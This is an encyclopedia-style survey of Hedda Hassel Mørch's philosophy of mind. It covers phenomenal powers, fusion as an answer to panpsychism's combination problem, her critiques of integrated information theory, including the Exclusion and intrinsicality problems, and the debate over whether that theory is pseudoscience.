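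John Wright accepts James's argument, but in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* (2024) he argues that Mørch must add to her version that the self has certain causal powers. Mørch had said something similar in her thesis, where the subject feels the pain and makes the effort, rather than the pain producing the effort directly. But this subject is nothing over and above its experience, and Wright may want a more substantial self. Another article, *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, extends the puzzle to structural features of sensations, which also seem well suited to survival, and concludes that none of physicalism, dualism and panpsychism helps to explain the match. Mørch could largely agree, since her explanation relies on the claim about powers, not on panpsychism by itself.

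### The later papers

In her 2018 paper, Mørch returned to the rival view from her thesis and examined whether dispositionalism, the view that basic properties are tendencies, entails panpsychism. She then applied the idea of phenomenal powers to three other debates.

Her 2019 chapter in Coleman's collection, "Phenomenal Knowledge Why", concerns what someone learns from a new experience. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the debate is over whether the person learns a fact or only gains abilities, such as recognising the experience. Mørch adds that some of this knowledge is knowledge of why something happens. Maya, for example, learns why people avoid pain. This makes it harder for physicalists to say that she gains only abilities, because knowing an explanation seems to involve knowing that something is true. Physicalists can still reply that she has learned a physical explanation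 in a new way.

In a 2020 article, Mørch discusses the meta-problem of consciousness, which is to explain why we think there is a hard problem. If brain processes produce this belief and consciousness plays no part, it looks like a coincidence that the belief is true. Chalmers had suggested that the phenomenal powers view might avoid this coincidence. Mørch draws on Harold Langsam, who argues that experiences can produce beliefs about their own nature in an intelligible way, as pain produces avoidance. Pain is a strong example because it so clearly makes us want to avoid it, but it is less obvious that an experience could, just by how it feels, produce a belief as theoretical as the belief that physics can't explain it.

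"How Can the Mental Ground the Physical?", a forthcoming chapter, applies the phenomenal powers view to Russellian panpsychism. If pain necessitates avoidance, the behaviour follows from how pain feels. Mørch's panpsychism therefore needs phenomenal powers, because they are what would let experience account for physical structure.

### Combination as fusion

Mørch first connected causation with the combination problem in her thesis. She planned to discuss the connection again at a January 2026 workshop in Bochum, listed on PhilPeople as "Panpsychism, non-physicalism, and the causal powers of consciousness".

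Panpsychists usually hold either that a complex mind consists of simple ones or that it emerges from them as something wholly new. The first view is hard to understand, because many subjects don't seem to add up to one. The second looks like getting something from nothing, which panpsychists say is the physicalist's mistake. Mørch proposes that the simple experiences cause the complex one and cease to exist in doing so. She borrows Pierfrancesco Basile's comparison of combining experiences to rivers joining in a sea.

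Suppose one stream of experience is pure red and another is pure blue, and together they cause a single experience of red fading into blue, with some purple in between. Mørch thinks this fusion is partly intelligible because experience continues and only changes its form, just as ordinary causation is partly intelligible when matter persists and changes shape. Consciousness that came from non-conscious matter would have no such continuity.

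Coleman objected that if two subjects become one, at least one of them must have died. Mørch replies with a case adapted from Parfit, in which the two halves of a person's brain are disconnected, work on different parts of a calculation, and are then joined again. The reunited person remembers working on both parts, so both earlier streams of experience continue in one. This reply depends on her view that a subject is nothing more than its experiences, and it fails if subjects are lasting things distinct from their experiences.

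The phenomenal powers view gives Mørch a further reason to prefer fusion. A person may have many motives at once but makes one effort in response to them, and she doubts that many tiny efforts could add up to that single effort. But fusion also raises a problem about causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Many philosophers accept a stronger version, on which there is always a sufficient cause at the level of particles. On that version, particles in a brain behave exactly as they would have if their experiences had never fused, so the new mind seems to make no difference.

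Mørch first replies that the fused mind still causes physical behaviour, because the simple experiences that would otherwise have caused it no longer exist. She admits that this requires odd laws, under which two quite different kinds of experience cause exactly the same behaviour. She scores her view −1 for elegance, compared with +1 for physicalism and −2 for a dualism on which mind and brain are each sufficient for the same action. She accepts a lower score than physicalism's because she thinks physicalism can't preserve our agency as we experience it.

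This reply fits badly with her evolutionary argument. If pain makes us avoid things because of how it feels, it would be remarkable if our avoidance always matched what separate particles would have done. In a footnote, Mørch suggests that experiences might fuse only when the results agree. For instance, a particle drawn to an object and another repelled by it might fuse only when the attraction and repulsion balance, leaving one undecided mind. This avoids a conflict with physics, but it brings back the kind of lucky match that phenomenal powers were supposed to explain.

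Her second reply is to question closure at the level of particles. She argues that the conservation of energy and the success of biology support the general principle, but that scientists have not shown that the laws of particle physics fully determine what happens in a living body. Particles could have tendencies that show up only in complex wholes. She cites Fred Boogerd and colleagues, who argued in 2005 that one can't predict how a network of chemical reactions in a cell behaves by studying its simpler parts. Chalmers objected in conversation that a complete description of the particles might still be enough to predict how the network behaves. The example shows that studying the parts separately has limits, but it does not show that new laws apply inside cells.

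Mørch put the difficulty more bluntly in a 2022 handout, *The fusion view of mental combination (and how IIT can help)*, where she says the main problem for her account is that there is no physical fusion in the brain. According to mainstream physics, she writes, particles behave the same inside and outside the brain. If fusion gives them a new inner nature, one would expect their behaviour to change too. She turns to integrated information theory for a principle that would specify when experiences fuse, but notes that this theory also leaves the particles' behaviour unchanged.

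## Her work on integrated information theory

Mørch got to know integrated information theory (IIT) firsthand. In 2017 she was a postdoc at both New York University and the Center for Sleep and Consciousness at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which Tononi co-directed. That year she explained the theory to general readers in *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, an article for the magazine Philosophy Now.

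### From experience to Φ

Tononi starts with axioms, which are features that he thinks every experience evidently has, and infers from them what a conscious physical system must be like. His group now lists five: an experience exists for itself, is specific, is unified, is definite and has structure. From the first, for example, they infer that a conscious system must have causes and effects within itself.

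The theory's measure of consciousness is Φ (phi), or integrated information. Mørch explains the information part as how much we can infer about a system's previous and next states from its present state. A brain's present state rules out most of the states it could have been in a moment ago. We can infer a lot from a retina's state about the light that has just reached it, but little about the retina's own past or future, because the environment determines these almost completely.

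Integration is the extent to which this information depends on connections between the system's parts. It is measured by how much information would be lost if the system were cut in two where the cut does the least damage. The two halves of a torn page still carry the same text, but cutting the cerebrum in two would destroy much of its information about itself.

Under the Exclusion postulate, a system is conscious only if it has more Φ than any system that overlaps it, including its own parts and any larger system that contains it. A neuron in the conscious area of a brain therefore has no consciousness of its own. Mørch suggests that in deep sleep the Φ of that area may fall below that of small groups of neurons, so that one mind breaks up into many very simple ones.

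The theory explains why the cerebellum doesn't directly support consciousness, even though it contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, because those neurons are much less interconnected than the cerebrum's. It also explains why consciousness disappears during epileptic seizures, although brain activity increases. These findings support the general idea that consciousness requires interconnection more than they support the exact formula or the Exclusion postulate. Researchers can calculate Φ exactly only for very simple systems, so tests on brains rely on estimates. Mørch calls the evidence controversial but significant.

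IIT sets no minimum level of Φ for consciousness, so even particles probably have a trace of it unless they belong to a system with higher Φ. Bacteria would be slightly conscious. A plant probably would not be, because its cells seem to have higher Φ than the whole plant, which makes it more like a society than an individual.

Mørch also considers what IIT, if correct, implies about computers. Today's computers can have as much information about themselves as a brain does, but each transistor connects to only a few others, so their Φ is very low however advanced they are. Future computers and robots might match or exceed human intelligence, she writes, but on traditional hardware they would be "either completely nonconscious or at best negligibly conscious". This follows IIT's position that consciousness depends on a system's internal causal structure, not its input–output behaviour.

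She adds that engineers could in principle build integrated machines by copying the structure of the brain, or by adding random connections to a population of machines and repeatedly selecting the most efficient and adaptable ones. She calls this an indirect path to significant artificial consciousness.

### The coarse-graining problem

In her 2018 *Erkenntnis* article, *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, Mørch asked whether IIT could help with the combination problem. Philip Goff had proposed that some relation between particles, which might be the spatial relation, bonds their experiences into one mind. But everything in space is spatially related, so any collection of objects would then have a single mind. Most panpsychists want to restrict unified minds to brains and certain other systems, perhaps including molecules or future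 computers and robots. Maximal Φ would give them a way to pick out those systems, and would give supporters of fusion a physical condition for when it happens.

The difficulty comes from how IIT treats scale. To find a conscious system under IIT, one has to describe it at the scale of space and time with the highest Φ. For a brain, this may be the scale of neurons and milliseconds rather than particles and nanoseconds.

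A coarser description of a system can have higher Φ than a finer one. For example, a system might have four switches in two pairs. If both switches in one pair are on, both switches in the other pair come on next. Otherwise, each switch in the other pair independently has a 30% chance of coming on. The coarser description covers only the pairs, and counts a pair as on when both its switches are on. An "on" pair always turns the other pair on, and an "off" pair leaves the other off 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). The pairs are therefore more predictable than the individual switches.

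The two levels can be compared by treating all states at each level as equally likely and cutting the connections from one pair to the other. The cut destroys about 0.78 bits of information at the level of pairs, but only about 0.57 bits at the level of switches. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes–no question when both answers are equally likely. Since Φ depends on the least damaging cut, the switches can't score above 0.57 on this simplified measure, while the pairs score 0.78.

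If a brain's Φ is highest at the level of neurons, nothing below that level affects what its experience is like. A brain with silicon neurons that worked exactly like ours would therefore have the same experience as a carbon one. Mørch argues that a Russellian panpsychist can't accept this. If experience is the inner nature of things, then experience and the laws of physics together determine how things behave. Silicon and carbon behave differently at small scales, so there must be some difference in experience between the two brains. The difference can't be in the experiences of the atoms, because under Exclusion atoms in a conscious brain have no experiences of their own.

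Simply dropping Exclusion would make a brain minus one neuron conscious alongside the whole brain, and could perhaps make the galaxy conscious too. It would also remove a neat explanation of why people lose consciousness under anaesthesia while their brains still have some Φ. If coarse-graining were dropped instead, neurons or even molecules might have more Φ than the brain at the level of particles, so a head could contain billions of minds but none that belonged to the whole person.

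Mørch proposes two smaller changes. The first is to apply Exclusion only within a given scale, and to allow consciousness at a larger scale only if Φ is higher there than at every smaller scale. Atoms could then have experiences while being part of a conscious brain, and carbon atoms' experiences could differ from silicon atoms'. But the smallest patch of green a person can see, which looks uniform, might then consist of smaller patches of blue and yellow. The experience would be both uniform and not uniform, unless experiences can differ from how they appear, which many panpsychists deny.

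The second change lets the fine structure of the brain affect the qualities of an experience but not its structure. Someone with silicon neurons would see tomatoes and grass in colour-like qualities we can't imagine, though these would differ from each other as much as red and green do. Their pain would feel different from ours but equally bad. This might also help with two other puzzles. Our experience seems to have less structure than our brains, but far more qualities than one would expect from about 17 kinds of fundamental particle. Perhaps the extra qualities encode the missing structure. Mørch says she can't explain how, but tentatively prefers this mystery to the conflict in her first proposal.

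The second change also limits her phenomenal powers view. If human pain and silicon pain both cause avoidance of harm, this effect must come from the badness they share, not from every aspect of how each feels. This fits her reply about pain asymbolia, where she attributed the power to cause avoidance to unpleasantness.

Matteo Grasso, a co-author of the latest version of IIT, sees a more basic conflict. He interprets IIT to mean that all properties are powers, whereas Russellian panpsychists usually regard experience as categorical. If those powers have no qualitative side, changing the rules about scale won't reconcile the two theories. Mørch mentions a view on which properties are both powers and qualities, and says Russellian panpsychism is compatible with it. Her account of pain as a feeling that makes us act is close to that view.

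### The intrinsicality trilemma

David Chalmers had briefly raised another objection to IIT. Consciousness seems to be intrinsic, meaning that whether someone is conscious depends on other things only through their effects on that person. Height is intrinsic in this sense, but being the tallest person in the room is not, because you can lose that property when someone taller walks in. Having maximal Φ is not intrinsic either, because it depends on how a system's Φ compares with that of other systems.

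In *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (2019), Mørch argues that almost every theory of consciousness faces a similar problem, because these three claims can't all be true:

- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems do not overlap.
- Consciousness consists of more fundamental properties, either physical ones or the simple experiences of particles.

Removing one neuron from the conscious area of a brain illustrates the conflict. The slightly smaller area would presumably still be conscious. An intact brain contains a physically identical group of neurons. If consciousness consists of more fundamental properties and depends only on what is inside a system, this group must be conscious too, so one conscious system lies inside another. The only way to keep the third claim is to say that the extra neuron stops the smaller group from being conscious, which makes consciousness depend on a system's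 surroundings.

Global Workspace Theory, one of IIT's main rivals, has the same problem. On this theory, a conscious brain has a "workspace" that makes information available to many of its subsystems, and a workspace without one of its neurons is usually still a workspace. If only the largest workspace is conscious, then whether a workspace is conscious depends on what surrounds it.

In IIT the relevant surroundings can be very far away. The Φ of a suitable grid can keep increasing as the grid grows. Mørch imagines connecting brains in such a grid until, perhaps with the trillionth brain, the whole grid has more Φ than any brain in it. Every brain then instantly loses its own consciousness, although nothing has changed inside most of them. Tononi told her that random noise in the connections would eventually stop Φ from rising. She replied that a noiseless grid seems possible in principle,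 and that less integrated conscious systems could raise the same problem.

One response is to accept that consciousness is extrinsic. But two overlapping systems could have exactly the same Φ, so this would not rule out overlap without a further rule for ties. Critics including the philosopher James Blackmon have proposed dropping Exclusion and accepting overlap instead. Mørch points out that this would not make consciousness intrinsic either. Calculating Φ involves holding the things outside a system fixed in their actual states, and a different background can change Φ even if the system itself stays the same. This is a good reply to anyone who drops Exclusion to make consciousness intrinsic, but it is less effective against someone who simply thinks that Tononi has not justified the postulate.

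Mørch therefore suggests that IIT's best option is to give up the third claim. Maximal Φ would then cause simple experiences to fuse into a complex one, which would not consist of anything simpler. An intrinsic property can have an extrinsic cause. Her proposal requires a new law of nature and some form of panpsychism, or a protoconscious version of it, but IIT already comes very close to panpsychism. IIT also offers one simple law that could apply to atoms, cells and brains.

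The grid makes this solution less attractive. If maximal Φ causes fusion, connecting one brain would immediately change minds an enormous distance away, which looks like action at a distance. There is nothing similarly strange about someone no longer being the tallest because of a person at the far end of a room. Mørch acknowledges this problem in a footnote but does not solve it. Her solution also rules out the first of her two repairs to IIT, which works only if complex minds consist of simple ones.

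### Can one mind be part of another?

Exclusion matters to both of these problems, but Mørch doesn't think Tononi's group has defended it well. She offers a new defence in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap* (2025), a draft on the online philosophy archive PhilArchive that she last edited on 16 June 2025. The paper was then under review, and PhilPeople lists no journal for it.

Tononi's group infers Exclusion from the axiom that every experience has definite borders. Mørch agrees with Chalmers that Exclusion doesn't follow. A country and the provinces inside it all have definite borders. The group also argues that it is simpler not to posit overlapping systems, but Mørch replies that the parts of a thing are not additional to the whole.

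Her own argument starts from the view in her thesis that a subject is just its experiences, which must be unified, or experienced together. Mørch adds that they must not be unified with any other experiences, since otherwise they would only be part of a larger subject. Suppose one subject has experiences A, B and C, while another has only A and B. The first subject can exist only if A and B are unified with C, and the second only if they are not. Mørch takes this contradiction from the philosopher Gregory Miller, and contributes replies to objections and a wider application.

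The rival view is that a subject is distinct from its experiences, which allows overlap because two subjects could have the same experience. Mørch repeats Hume's point that we find no such subject when we look inward, and adds that we don't need one to explain why our experiences are unified. Positing two for a single experience would be even less economical. These are reasons to prefer her view, but they do not show that overlap is impossible.

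Luke Roelofs rejects the requirement that a subject's experiences not be unified with any others. On Roelofs's view, a person's visual experiences can form a subject even though they are unified with the person's auditory experiences. Mørch answers that we can easily conceive of the visual experiences not forming a subject of their own, but we can't conceive of a unified set of experiences lacking a subject if the set isn't unified with anything else. This suggests that being unified isn't enough to make a set of experiences a subject. It doesn't show that a subject can never be part of a larger one, because something else might make the smaller set a subject.

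If her argument works, Global Workspace Theory and most other theories need a rule like Exclusion. Cosmopsychism, the view that the whole universe has a single mind, would be false in its strict form, because it makes our minds parts of the cosmic one. The Hogan twins, who are joined at the head and share some sensory information, could have very similar experiences but never literally the same one. The argument also counts against Mørch's first repair to IIT, which allows particles to have minds of their own inside a conscious brain.

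### The pseudoscience dispute

In 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. Mørch responds in an undated talk, summarized in the University of Oslo abstract *The Integrated Information Theory (IIT)*. She agrees that IIT is not purely scientific but says the rest is philosophy, not pseudoscience. She argues that no theory of consciousness can be purely empirical, because of the nature of the subject. For example, IIT's rivals also have to take a position on Exclusion, and they seem to have no firmer basis for accepting or rejecting it.

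This is a good defence against critics who object to IIT merely because it contains philosophy. It doesn't show that the philosophy is sound, and Mørch accepts that critics may still find IIT's philosophical claims less plausible than those of other theories.

In September 2023, she discussed IIT with Jonathan Birch on a philosophy blog. In *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part II*, Birch had described how idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, influenced IIT. He doubted that experiments could settle disputes between scientists with such different starting points. In *Is IIT empirically testable, and what does it say about the metaphysics*, Mørch largely agreed, but argued that one can separate the theory's main empirical claim, that consciousness goes with maximal Φ, from its philosophy. Physicalists, dualists and panpsychists could all accept that claim.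 She also noted that physicalism, which other theories typically assume, is itself a philosophical view.

Testing it would still be difficult. Φ is hard to measure, and scientists need signs of consciousness that don't presuppose one of the theories they are testing. They also disagree about whether someone can have an experience without being able to report it or use it in reasoning, so they may draw different conclusions from the same result.

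Birch replied in *Consciousness and the Overton window of science, Part IV* that the separated claim would be too weak to prevail over rival theories. If researchers established that consciousness depends on the back of the cortex, several theories would fit that finding, and researchers would have to choose the one that explains it best. A bare correlation with Φ explains nothing. The full theory offers an explanation, but it holds that neurons exist only in a derived sense, for conscious subjects, and most neuroscientists would hardly recognise this as an explanation.

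Larissa Albantakis, who works on IIT with Tononi, answered in the comments that the theory does explain consciousness in physical terms, through the causal role of each unit in the system. For instance, it suggests that experiences of space require a grid-like structure in the brain. Such predictions give scientists more to test than a correlation with a single number, but they do not test the claim that neurons exist only in a derived sense.

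Birch also reported that Tononi had told him IIT is not a form of Russellian panpsychism. This is consistent with Mørch's view, since she had already argued that the two theories are incompatible unless one of IIT's principles changes. But it means the combined theory she hopes for is her own proposal, not an interpretation that IIT's originator accepts. Birch did not want the dispute to make IIT off limits, and he warned against discouraging young scientists from working on radical ideas.

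The argument over IIT's status has continued. In April 2025, *Nature Neuroscience* published *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), whose many authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Its title uses "unscientific", which is milder than "pseudoscience" and closer to what Mørch concedes about IIT, though she thinks that every other theory of consciousness also goes beyond what science alone can establish.
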